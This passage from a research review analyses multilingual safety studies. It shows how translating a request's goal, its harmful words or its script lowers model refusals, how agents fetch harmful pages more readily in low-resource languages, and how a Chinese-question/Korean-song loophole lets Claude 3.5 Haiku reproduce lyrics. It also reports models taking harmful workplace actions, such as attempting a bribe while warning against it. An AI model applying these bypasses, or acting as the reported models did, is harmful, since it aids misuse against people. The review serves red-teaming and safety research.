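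A few labels can change this result. With the second grader's labels, both Spanish swaps passed, at 0.017 and 0.025. They also passed with the first grader's labels when the outcome was unsafe compliance instead of refusal, at 0.037 and 0.047. But each combination of grader and outcome was corrected separately, so these tests gave the swaps extra chances to pass and don't count as independent confirmation.

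Mistral's Spanish swap is the only one whose effect is clearly significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This finding is exploratory because the team added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results. It still passed a stricter correction covering all the swaps and language differences for the four models, with a corrected p-value of about 0.00001.

The separate effects of translating the goal are also fairly secure. Three of the four effects for Gemini and DeepSeek survived a correction over all 46 tests run on those models, while no effect of translating the instruction did. This alone doesn't show that the goal matters more, because one effect can pass a significance test and another fail even when the difference between them could easily be chance. The swap contrast tests that difference directly. Except for Mistral in Spanish, the evidence that a translated goal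 lowers refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers refusal more than a translated instruction does.

### Is it really the language of the goal?

In the 190 requests, translated goals averaged 14.3 Chinese characters and translated instructions averaged 6.1. Translating the goal therefore puts more than twice as much foreign text into the prompt as translating the instruction, and the extra text might be what weakens refusal.

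By a rough calculation, the length of the translated text could alone account for Gemini's Chinese result, but it fits Mistral's Spanish result poorly. If refusals fell in proportion to the number of characters translated, translating the instruction into Chinese should lower the refusal rate about 43% as much as translating the goal. By the second grader's labels, translating the instruction lowered Gemini's rate by 3.1 points and translating the goal lowered it by 8.1, a ratio of 38%. For Mistral in Spanish, the drops were 0.5 and 12.6 points, a ratio of 4%. The paper does not give lengths for Spanish, but the instructions would have to be tiny compared with the goals to produce that ratio. An experiment with long instructions and short goals would show whether length explains the difference.

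Translation quality could also differ between the parts. Zhou and colleagues translated each part back into English and measured how closely the text matched the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions scored 0.813 in Chinese and goals 0.761, with a smaller gap in Spanish (0.898 and 0.876). They then split the requests into those where the instruction scored higher and those where the goal did. All three positive swaps for Gemini and DeepSeek stayed positive in both groups. Where the goal scored higher, which makes poor translation of the goal a less likely explanation, the swaps were 2.3, 4.1 and 4.7 points. But that group had fewer than 50 requests in each case, so those figures amount to a net difference of only one or two requests and don't rule out an effect of translation quality.

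Misunderstanding probably does not explain Gemini's result, although Gemini could restate both parts of only about 70% of the prompts. When the researchers kept only the requests where it had understood both versions being compared, the Spanish swap was +4.6 points (130 requests) and the Chinese swap was +6.0 (133 requests), both close to the original 5.3. The Spanish figure is no longer significant on its own (p = 0.070), partly because the sample is smaller. There was no such check for Mistral, which had the largest swap.

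The grading could also be at fault. Two annotators labelled 185 responses by hand without knowing which model or version had produced them. They agreed on 183 of the refusal labels, and on 182 of the 183 responses where both gave a definite answer about unsafe compliance. The main automatic grader mostly erred by overcounting unsafe responses. It marked 20 as unsafe, while the annotators' final labels marked 15, so the reported rates of unsafe compliance are probably somewhat high. The swap contrasts should be less affected, provided the grader overcounts by a similar amount in both versions. Other small scoring choices also matter for effects of this size. Counting Gemini's ten empty responses as non-refusals would have increased its swap contrasts by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

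### Requests the study leaves out

The automatic check on the prompts was less reliable than the grading of responses, and no person validated it. The team sampled 45 copyright requests. Of these, 28 reached the check, and none of those passed in all nine versions. The checker marked 24 of the 28 as having lost their original meaning in English, although nobody had changed them. Only 3 of 20 requests about chemical and biological harm remained, mostly because the checker returned no verdict on the others. The results mainly concern cybercrime, other illegal activity, misinformation and harassment.

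So they give no evidence about recalled content, such as song lyrics, or about supplied text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests supplied text, using web pages that an agent retrieves.

The harmless requests are too few to show whether the effect is specific to harmful goals. The team began with 100 requests that are acceptable but sound alarming, and 50 remained in all nine versions. The swap contrasts for these ranged from −8.0 to +6.0 points, and none differed clearly from zero. Each request changes the refusal rate by two points. If translating the goal lowered refusal equally for harmless requests, that would suggest a general loss of sensitivity to alarming words, whereas a drop only for harmful requests would mean the models were getting worse at distinguishing the two.

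The fixed English frame also limits what the study can show about real speech. Even the version with both parts in Chinese keeps the English joining words, whereas a bilingual speaker might do the reverse and put a few English words into a Spanish sentence. Many of the mixed prompts also read badly. Requiring a naturalness score of at least 3 out of 5 would have kept 95% of the prompts in one single-language version but only 44% in one mixed version.

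Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested that arrangement in ten languages. About 60% of each prompt was in the speaker's own language, which also supplied the grammar, and the rest was in English. Compared with prompts in a single language, average harm rates rose from 9% to 68% for Phi-4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 18% to 72% for Mistral-7B. These increases are far larger than those in the October study, but the models are small and GPT-4o was the only grader. The English words could appear anywhere the grammar allowed, so the results do not show whether the language of the instruction or the language of the goal made the difference.

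Zhou and colleagues also did not tell the models which language to answer in, and some of Gemini's replies in the pilot were in Chinese. Part of the goal's effect could therefore come from the language of the response.

### Translating only the harmful words

Chinese and Spanish both have plenty of training text, while the worst failures of 2023 were in languages with much less, such as Zulu. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) extend partial translation to such languages. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless twin of the same structure. For example, "write a guide to stealing a bicycle" might be paired with "write a guide to repairing a bicycle". They translated only the words that differ, in this case "stealing". This is less than the whole stated goal, since "a bicycle" stays in English.

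Ifebi and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, across 18 languages. With only the harmful words translated, Llama failed to refuse 82% of the prompts in Yoruba, 85% in Zulu and 46% in Guarani. With the whole prompt translated, it failed to refuse 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu. Translating a few words was therefore enough to remove most refusals in those two languages. Failure rates rose less steeply from high-resource to low-resource languages with partial translation than with full translation. The researchers also examined harm signals inside the models. They suggest that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the language of a prompt, but they did not test this directly.

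These figures overstate the danger by an unknown amount, because any response that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, and the filter for garbled text would miss a fluent answer to the wrong question. Such answers are a real possibility because Google Translate translated the harmful words one at a time, without the rest of the sentence as context.

There is also no reversed version, with the shared words in Yoruba and the harmful ones in English. Llama's refusals might have disappeared because the harmful words were in Yoruba, or because the English sentence contained some Yoruba, regardless of which words. Zhou and colleagues' swap contrast could distinguish these explanations, but they have applied it only to Chinese and Spanish.

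## Does an agent respond to the user's language, the page's or the answer's?

The models discussed so far only answered requests. An agent can also act on them, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. If a user asks for help with something harmful and gives the address of a web page, the agent must decide whether to fetch the page and what to write after reading it. The request, the page and the answer can each be in a different language, and changing any of these languages might make the agent less likely to refuse at either step.

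*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Aditya Nawal, Manit Baser and Mohan Gurusamy, National University of Singapore, October 2026) varies the languages of the request, the page and the answer one at a time. Models fetched pages for harmful requests much more often when the request was not in English. Translating only the page had no consistent effect on harm. The closed models gave more harmful answers when they were required to answer in the page's language, mainly in Chinese and Hindi.

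### Fetching a page and answering from it

Nawal and colleagues paired each of 296 harmful requests with a page that directly helps with the harm. The largest group, 80 requests, is for copyrighted text. The rest concern cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, misinformation, harassment and other harmful or illegal acts. The researchers gave each model one tool, which fetches the text of a page. They also instructed it, in an English system prompt, to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before using the tool. A model that used the tool received a saved copy of the page and then wrote its answer.

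They measure the two decisions separately:

admission rate: AR = P(*c* = 1)

post-admission harm rate: HR = P(*h* = 1 | *c* = 1, *s* = 1)

Here *c* is 1 if the model fetches the page, *h* is 1 if its final answer is harmful, and *s* is 1 if the answer could be scored. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the share of all requests that end in a harmful answer after a fetch. If a model fetches pages for 40% of requests and half of its answers after a fetch are harmful, that share is 20%.

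GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. A model can get a 3 for engaging with the request and offering related content without precautions, even if the answer gives no usable help. The harm rates here therefore probably overstate unsafe compliance.

A high admission rate does not always lead to harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched the page for 49.2% of the English requests, but only 21.4% of its answers were then harmful. Nearly all harmful responses did come after a fetch, though. When models did not fetch the page, only 2.0% of their responses were harmful. Gemma-4-31B was the main exception, and its rate in these cases was 24.5% in Igbo.

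Nawal and colleagues use the term "Safety Loss through Interlingual Processing" (SLIP) for changes in safety that go with a change of language. It has two versions, one for each decision, where *L* is the language being compared with English:

admission-side SLIP = AR (request in *L*) − AR (request in English)

response-side SLIP = HR (answer required in *L*) − HR (answer required in English)

### Translating the request

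One study tested ten models with requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and kept the page in English. The average admission rate rose from 46.9% for English requests to 67.4% across the other six languages, and it rose for every model.

Each cell in the table lists group averages, as percentages, for English / Chinese and Hindi / the four lower-resource languages. The closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

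| Models | Admission rate | Post-admission harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3–14B) | 61.7 / 75.6 / 92.1 | 64.3 / 58.4 / 52.7 |
| Two larger open models (27–31B) | 33.1 / 41.0 / 39.9 | 56.0 / 64.2 / 62.8 |
| Four closed models | 39.1 / 43.7 / 70.9 | 46.5 / 67.2 / 60.7 |

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how the two rates combine. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

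| Request language | Pages fetched (of 296) | Harmful answers | Post-admission harm rate | Harmful answers as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63 | 28 | 44.4% | 9.5% |
| Chinese | 70 | 53 | 75.7% | 17.9% |
| Hindi | 73 | 46 | 63.0% | 15.5% |
| Swahili | 133 | 86 | 64.7% | 29.1% |
| Lao | 169 | 87 | 51.5% | 29.4% |
| Haitian Creole | 218 | 80 | 36.9% | 27.0% |
| Igbo | 229 | 183 | 79.9% | 61.8% |

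In Chinese, Haiku fetched only seven more pages than in English, so almost all the extra harm came from what it wrote afterwards. In Haitian Creole, it fetched more than three times as many pages as in English, and the number of harmful answers nearly tripled even though the harm rate after a fetch was lower. Judged by that rate alone, Haiku would seem safer in Haitian Creole than in English.

That rate is also hard to compare across languages because it is based on different requests in each. The 63 requests that passed in English may be unusually mild or unusually easy to answer. Nawal and colleagues therefore looked only at requests for which each model had fetched the page in English. For the closed models, harm on these requests was 45.2% in English and between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages, so a different mix of requests can't explain most of the rise.

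### Do models just fetch more of everything?

In Igbo, a model might fetch more pages because it has more trouble working out what the user wants and so needs more information. To test this, the researchers kept the same pages but replaced the harmful request with a harmless request for a summary. The table shows the percentage of requests for which models fetched the page.

| Request language | Closed models: harmful | Closed models: harmless | Gap in points | Gap for small open models |
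|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.1 | 95.5 | 56.5 | 35.5 |
| Chinese | 44.0 | 96.1 | 52.1 | 28.0 |
| Hindi | 43.4 | 94.7 | 51.3 | 13.1 |
| Swahili | 55.0 | 96.0 | 41.0 | 4.1 |
| Igbo | 73.3 | 95.3 | 22.0 | 1.4 |

The closed models' gap was 56.5 points in English and 22.0 in Igbo. In Chinese and Hindi, it was only about five points smaller than in English. The small models barely distinguished harmful from harmless requests in Igbo.

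The harmless requests are an informative control, even though their fetch rate was already about 95% and had little room to rise. The closed models' odds of fetching a page for a harmful request rose from 0.64 in English to 2.75 in Igbo, a factor of about 4.3. If their odds for harmless requests had risen by the same factor, the harmless rate would have gone from 95.5% to about 99%. It was 95.3%, so a general tendency to fetch more pages is not a good explanation for the rise on harmful requests.

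The researchers also removed the address, told the four closed models to consult the web, and let them choose where to look. Average admission was 14.9% in English and ranged from 23.9% in Hindi to 57.9% in Igbo in the other languages. Models sometimes chose news or safety pages. Counting only addresses that served the harmful goal, the rates were 14.8% in English and 22.2% to 46.0% in the other languages. Almost all the English fetches were for copyrighted text, and without those requests the English rate was 1.6%.

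### How much of the effect comes from translation?

If a translation softens a request, a model has less reason to refuse it. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check the translated requests, so they used other models instead. The strictest check accepted 202 of the 296 Igbo requests. On those, average admission across the ten models was still 23.3 points higher than in English, compared with 27.5 points on the full set.

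To better estimate how much the wording matters, the researchers translated the requests back into English before showing them to the closed models. The models fetched the page for 39.1% of the original requests and 50.0% of those that had passed through Igbo. About a third of the Igbo increase therefore remained when the text was in English again, probably because translation had altered the wording. This may overestimate the effect of wording, because the second translation can add errors of its own.

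For Chinese, the same test gave 45.6%, slightly above the 44.0% for requests in Chinese. Altered wording could therefore explain the whole increase in the closed models. The Hindi increase is also uncertain, since it fell from 4.3 to 1.0 points when a different model did the translation. The results also depend on the 80 copyright requests. Without them, the closed models' admission rate was 24.9% in English, 26.6% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.2% in the four lower-resource languages. There is good evidence that these models fetch more pages for harmful requests in the lower-resource languages, but not much that they do so in Chinese or Hindi.

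Script also affects refusal, even when the language stays the same. When the researchers rewrote the Chinese requests in the Latin alphabet, the closed models' admission rate rose from 43.9% to 74.4%. For Hindi, it rose from 43.4% to 69.7%. Perhaps text unlike the model's training data weakens refusal, and low-resource languages are one example of such text. But romanised Chinese is more ambiguous than Chinese characters, so the models may have understood less.

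### Translating only the page

In the next test, the researchers kept the request in English and translated the page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. Average post-admission harm fell by 0.9 points in the four small models and by 3.1 points in the closed models, with no consistent pattern across languages. The two larger open models don't provide a fair comparison because they had different length limits for English and translated pages.

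The user's goal was still in English in this test, so the models could recognise the harm before they saw any foreign text. They also answered mostly in English, with group averages ranging from 83% to 98% of answers. Translating the supplied text may have had so little effect because it left the goal in English and usually didn't change the language of the answer.

The harmless answers changed somewhat. Refusals fell from 49.1% to 43.2% of the closed models' answers, while 9.0% of answers now cited trouble with the page's language. An answer that cites trouble reading a Swahili page doesn't necessarily mean the model detected that the request was harmful.

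### Requiring an answer in the page's language

Nawal and colleagues kept the English request and translated page, and changed the response language by adding an instruction to answer either in English or in the page's language. They compared requests for which a model had fetched the page and received a score under both instructions. Over 1,448 such pairs in the closed models, harm rose from 50.3% to 57.4%.

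The table breaks down the harm rates by language, with English answers first and answers in the page's language second.

| Models | Chinese and Hindi pages | Igbo and Swahili pages |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 51.9% → 64.2% | 48.5% → 49.9% |
| Larger open models | 53.8% → 66.3% | 60.0% → 59.2% |
| Small open models | 81.4% → 79.6% | 78.6% → 65.4% |

Some of these averages depend heavily on one model. GPT-4.1's harm rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, and without GPT-4.1 the closed models' rate in Igbo and Swahili would have risen by 9.2 points instead of 1.4. Most of the larger open models' increase came from Qwen-3.5-27B in Chinese. The closed models' overall rise depends less on any one model, since it stays between 5.9 and 9.6 points whichever model is left out.

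Lost refusals explain only part of the extra harm. In the closed models, 183 answers became harmful when the response language changed and 80 stopped being harmful, a net increase of 103. Lost refusals account for 36 of these, and another 36 come from cases where the model had cited a language problem when told to answer in English, then helped when it could answer in the page's language. The share of refusals fell by 7.8 points in Chinese and 9.9 in Hindi, but rose by 7.3 in Igbo and 17.6 in Swahili. The increases in Igbo and Swahili are hard to explain if models simply refuse less outside English.

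This result is harder to interpret because the models could see the instruction about the answer's language before they decided whether to fetch the page. Closed models gave 1,914 scored answers after a fetch when told to answer in English and 1,602 when told to use the page's language, presumably in large part because they fetched fewer pages. The harm rate among these answers rose from 43.5% to 57.4%, but those rates imply that the number of harmful answers rose by only about a tenth, from about 830 to 920. Comparing matched pairs avoids part of this problem, but it leaves out every request where the instruction stopped the model from fetching the page.

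Native speakers checked the automatic grading only in English, Chinese and Hindi. They each graded 400 answers and gave the same grade as GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of them, respectively. These languages include the two where requiring the page's language had its clearest effect, so the lack of human checks in other languages matters less for this result than for harm rates in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In those four languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades matched GPT-4o's on whether an answer was harmful in 73% to 86% of cases, and Gemini classified fewer answers as harmful. Admission rates don't depend on a grader, because they only count uses of the tool.

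### Refusals and answers that merely failed

To separate refusals from capability failures, the researchers had another model sort a sample of the harmless answers into refusals, language deflections, unusable answers and answers that looked harmful after all. In a language deflection, the agent declines because of the language of the page or answer. An unusable answer is generic, incoherent or based on a misunderstanding.

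The table shows the results when models had to answer in the page's language. Each cell gives the percentages of refusals / language deflections / unusable answers. The remaining responses looked harmful.

| Page and answer language | Small open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.5 / 8.4 / 28.4 | 76.6 / 5.8 / 11.7 |
| Hindi | 30.5 / 25.7 / 39.0 | 77.9 / 9.4 / 5.4 |
| Igbo | 8.9 / 19.3 / 69.6 | 81.3 / 9.3 / 4.9 |
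| Swahili | 25.0 / 16.9 / 54.7 | 90.9 / 1.5 / 4.6 |

In Igbo, fewer than one in ten of the small models' harmless answers were refusals. The closed models mostly refused. No person checked these labels, and a generic answer could be a deliberate way of withholding help. If generic answers don't count as failures, the small models' share of deflections and failures falls from 79.2% to 62.5% in Igbo and Swahili, and from 51.5% to 34.5% in Chinese and Hindi.

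The same problem affects the test with translated requests. The small models' post-admission harm fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% of their answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test without tools, these models could restate the goal of 99.2% of the English requests and 10.0% of the Igbo ones. They still fetched the page for nearly all the Igbo requests.

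The closed models understood far more, restating 73.5% of the goals in Igbo and more than 90% in the other three lower-resource languages. Yet across the four languages, answers were harmful about as often when the model could restate the goal (75.0%) as when it could not (76.3%). One possible reason is that a model that can't follow an Igbo request can still read a page of harmful instructions in English and pass them on. If so, failing to understand a request prevents less harm with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent can find out what the user meant.

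### What a translated request still combines

As in the chat tests, translating the whole request changes the language of the instruction, the stated goal and usually the answer together, so the results don't show which one matters. When requests were in Chinese or Hindi, only 5.8% of the closed models' answers were in English.

The language of the answer could plausibly account for a good part of the harm that seems to come from the language of the request. Translating the request into Chinese or Hindi raised the closed models' average post-admission harm by 20.7 points. Requiring answers in those languages, with the request in English, raised it by 12.3 points in the matched pairs. This comparison is rough, and one figure shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because the tests used different sets of requests and the page was in English in one and translated in the other.

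It is less clear whether the response language affects admission. The model decides whether to fetch the page before it writes its answer, but it may already be set to answer in the user's language. An experiment could separate the effects of request language and response language by translating the request and instructing the model to answer in English. Nawal and colleagues did not include that combination, nor did they translate only the stated goal, as Zhou and colleagues did for ordinary chat.

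### Tests with other tools and attacks

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated users' tasks into 11 languages but left the tools and documents in English, since many real systems work that way. Their security test contains 400 tasks in which hostile text is meant to make an agent misuse its tools. Agents performed worse and were less secure when the tasks were in other languages, and the losses were larger where more of the input was translated. Unlike in the retrieval study, the hostile text was always in English, so a failure to recognise harm in another language can't fully explain the weaker security.

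A group of government AI safety institutes, by contrast, translated the tools as well. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests of two unnamed models in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user was malicious. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or page contained a hostile instruction, or the task was easy to carry out unsafely. Native or fluent speakers of each language judged the results.

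The larger model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger model. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the network's earlier exercise with ordinary chat, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

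The agent results are too noisy to rule out a real language effect. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about eight points. The pass rate also doesn't measure refusal alone, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to carry it out. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. Some translated tools broke because a name had changed in the task but not in the tool. Automatic graders would not have judged the results reliably, since they disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the network's first results in July 2025, so the models are old by now.

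The result can depend on what is translated. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and the tool's description into the language of the request, the closed models' admission rate rose by a further 5.8 to 12.1 points, possibly because the system prompt's instruction to check whether a request was safe worked less well in translation. A test that keeps the system prompt in English could therefore make a fully localised product look safer than it is.

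### Newer models and harmful actions

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would carry out harmful actions, and it included the newest models. It gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and 108 unethical workplace requests, such as removing women from a list of job candidates. Each request came in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi, with and without social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had approved it. The researchers also compared a neutral system prompt with one that told the model to refuse unethical requests. Another model judged whether the tool use carried out the harm.

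Because models differ so much, Bonás and colleagues compared each model's rate of harmful actions with its own rate in English. The table shows the number of models with a higher / lower / equal rate.

| Language | With ethical prompt | With neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 18 / 8 / 4 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 13 / 11 / 6 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 22 / 4 / 4 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 7 / 9 / 14 | 19 / 7 / 4 |

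After correction for multiple tests, harmful actions were significantly more common in Hindi and Portuguese than in English with the ethical prompt, and in Hindi and Spanish with the neutral one. The Hindi result with the neutral prompt was no longer significant when only the 102 scenarios with complete data were included. The gap can be much larger for individual models. With the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of trials in English and 40.22% in Hindi. On average, though, the system prompt mattered more than the language. Replacing the ethical prompt with the neutral one raised the overall rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%.

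The system prompt was also always in the same language as the request, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests from Portuguese, and no one checked the translations systematically. Because the Portuguese requests were the originals, poor translation can't explain the Portuguese result, but the English translation might have made the harm unusually obvious.

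The study also shows that counting refusals is not enough for agents, because a model can refuse or object and still take a harmful action. The judge found this combination in 8.57% of the 16,822 cases in which a model used a tool to do something substantial. For example, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while warning that bribery was illegal. With the ethical prompt, the share reached 40% in Chinese, but Llama-3.1-8B produced about four fifths of those cases. The exact rates are uncertain because the only human check of the judge covered 83 responses in Portuguese and confirmed this label in 14 of 21 cases.

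GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each went through 6,480 trials without taking a harmful action or using a tool at all. Gemini was able to use the tools, since it completed all 110 harmless tasks in a separate control. The trials are variations on the same 108 requests, so they are weaker evidence than 6,480 unrelated requests would be, but they cover all five languages and both system prompts.

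Haiku's perfect score contrasts with its results in the retrieval study, where it fetched the page for 77.4% of harmful requests in Igbo. The tasks are different, and a model may refuse less often when asked to read a page than when asked to falsify a record. The languages also differ, since Lumen-bench has no low-resource language. In the retrieval study, Haiku's admission rate barely rose in Hindi, from 21.3% to 24.7%. Its perfect score in five widely used languages therefore gives little reason to expect the same in Igbo.

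## Is copyrighted text guarded by its own language or by the language of the question?

A user can ask in Chinese for the lyrics of a Korean song. Because the model recalls the lyrics, researchers can change the language of the question without changing the language of the protected text. *Beyond English* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with lyrics and questions in four languages. In two of the seven models, refusal depended mainly on the language of the song. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, it depended on both languages and on a short instruction about which language to answer in. The results describe models released in 2023 and 2024, but they cover copyright requests, which the October 2026 study of instructions and goals does not.

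### Three reasons why lyrics may not appear

A model asked for song lyrics may refuse, may never have memorised them, or may invent some and present them as real. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *SHIELD* that an answer can contain little protected text either because the model lawfully refused or because it had not memorised the text. Counting copied words can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of memory.

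Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but usually invented text instead of reciting the requested work. Its answers also became much less coherent, so the intervention may have damaged its recall as well.

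Chen and colleagues measured refusal, copying and invention. One of their two measures of copying is the longest run of consecutive tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that the answer shares with the song. The other, ROUGE-L, allows gaps. If *m* is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both, and the answer and the song have *a* and *s* tokens, then

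ROUGE-L = 2*m* ÷ (*a* + *s*).

An answer that copies exactly half of a 200-token song scores 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. A refusal scores slightly above zero because it shares a few common words with the song. GPT-4o refused every request and averaged between 0.04 and 0.08.

The invention rate is the share of lines in the model's lyrics that don't belong to the song. GPT-4o counted these lines, and its figures correlated fairly well (0.85) with human ones on 100 answers.

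### The GPT-3.5-Turbo results

The researchers chose 50 popular songs in each of English, Chinese, Korean and French. They asked about each song in all four languages, for a total of 800 requests per model. The question was "What are the lyrics of the song [title] by [singer]?" or its translation, followed by an instruction to answer in the song's language. The table shows the percentage of requests that GPT-3.5-Turbo refused, with averages added.

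| Song language | English question | Chinese question | Korean question | French question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 90 | 96 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Chinese | 20 | 28 | 14 | 96 | 39.5 |
| Korean | 26 | 20 | 22 | 94 | 40.5 |
| French | 64 | 60 | 54 | 90 | 67.0 |
| Average | 51.0 | 49.5 | 46.5 | 95.0 | 60.5 |

The averages differ by up to 55.5 points between song languages and up to 48.5 points between question languages. On these figures, the song's language matters slightly more, as Chen and colleagues conclude. But almost all of the difference between question languages comes from French. Without the French questions, the averages for the question languages lie within 4.5 points of each other, while those for the song languages run from about 21% to 93%. So the song's language largely determined refusal for questions in English, Chinese or Korean, but hardly mattered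 for questions in French.

GPT-3.5-Turbo refused less often when the song was in French and more often when the question was in French. With English questions, it refused 94% of the time for English songs and 64% for French songs. With French questions, it refused 100% of the time for English songs and 90% for French songs. A test that changed both languages together would have missed these effects because they roughly cancelled.

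Differences between the songs themselves weaken the comparison between song languages. Zhou and colleagues kept the harmful goal the same when they put it into Spanish, but the Chinese and English hits are different songs, and a Chinese hit may be less famous worldwide or rarer in the training data. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have refused less often for the Chinese songs because it did not identify them as protected works.

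The test also included no songs that are free to copy, so it can't show whether the models refused because of copyright or would refuse to recite any lyrics. Models sometimes refuse to recite texts that are out of copyright. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Claude 3 refused to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859. One of the Korean texts in Chen and colleagues' worked examples is a 1926 poem by Han Yong-un, who died in 1944, so it is probably out of copyright too.

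### "Answer in Chinese"

Chen and colleagues told the models which language to answer in because some models otherwise translated the lyrics into the language of the question. The response language therefore always matched the song's language, so the table can't separate their effects.

They then repeated the test on five models without the instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusal rate for English questions rose from 20% to 98% when the songs were Chinese and from 26% to 100% when they were Korean. The other four models changed much less, except for Llama-3-70B on some of the Chinese songs.

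Without the instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average refusal rate ranged from 74% to 99% across song languages and from 71.5% to 100% across question languages. The question's language now mattered slightly more than the song's, so for this model, one short sentence in the prompt determines which of the two matters more.

The instruction lowered refusal even when the model would presumably have answered in Chinese or Korean anyway. Refusal fell from 64% to 28% for Chinese questions about Chinese songs, and from 68% to 22% for Korean questions about Korean songs. A change in the language of the answer therefore probably doesn't explain these drops. Being told to answer at all may make the model less likely to refuse, although the same instruction barely affected English questions about English songs (98% and 94%).

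### Do the claims hold for the other models?

The claim that the song's language matters more than the question's holds for Gemini 2.0 and Llama-3-70B. Gemini's average refusal rate ranged from 0% to 19% by song language and from 3% to 6.5% by question language. Llama's ranged from 0% to 47% by song language and from 13% to 20% by question language. But the two models differed in which songs they refused. Gemini refused some of the English songs and none of the others, while Llama refused no English songs and nearly half of the French ones. GPT-4o refused everything and the two Mistral models refused almost nothing, so their results can't be used to test the claim.

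Chen and colleagues also say that French questions produced the highest refusal rates in every model, but their table contradicts this. The claim is clearly true only of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Llama refused 40 of 200 French questions and 36 of 200 Chinese ones, a small difference. Gemini refused more often in Chinese (13) than in French (11). Neither Mistral model refused any French questions, though each refused at least one in another language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every French question, but they also refused every English one.

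The strong French effect in GPT-3.5-Turbo could come from the wording of the question, since each language had only one version. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, found that rephrasing the same request could change how much protected text a model's answer contained.

Models might also refuse more when the question and the protected text share a language. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no sign of this, with 58.5% refusal when the two matched and 61.2% when they didn't. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) did find such an effect for court documents supplied with the request. It tested requests to summarise or translate the same sensitive texts, with the instruction in the language of either the text or the answer. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama, and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS,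 when the instruction was in the language of the text. An odds ratio of 1.6 would raise a refusal rate of 5% to about 8%.

### Answers without real lyrics

A model that rarely refuses can still fail to reveal the real lyrics, because it can invent lines instead. The next table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's average refusal rate and its invention rate. The last column is the share of requests it answered multiplied by the share of lines that were real, which gives a rough measure of how much of the real lyrics it exposed.

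| Song language | Refused | Invented lines | Answered × real |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 22% | 4% |
| Chinese | 39.5% | 75% | 15% |
| Korean | 40.5% | 97% | 2% |
| French | 67% | 25% | 25% |

The model refused requests for Chinese and Korean songs least often. Measured by how much of the real lyrics it reproduced, however, French songs were the most exposed and Korean songs the least, because the model apparently knew few Korean lyrics. These figures are approximate, since answers vary in length and the English invention rate is probably based on about ten answers. Gemini and Llama also invented far more in Korean (86% and 79% of lines) than in English (23% and 27%).

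The most striking case is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused at least 96% of requests in 15 of the 16 language combinations, but only 28% when the question was in Chinese and the song was in Korean. Neither language alone explains the low rate, since Haiku refused every Chinese question about songs in the other three languages and nearly every question about Korean songs in the other three. Chen and colleagues call this a loophole that people could exploit.

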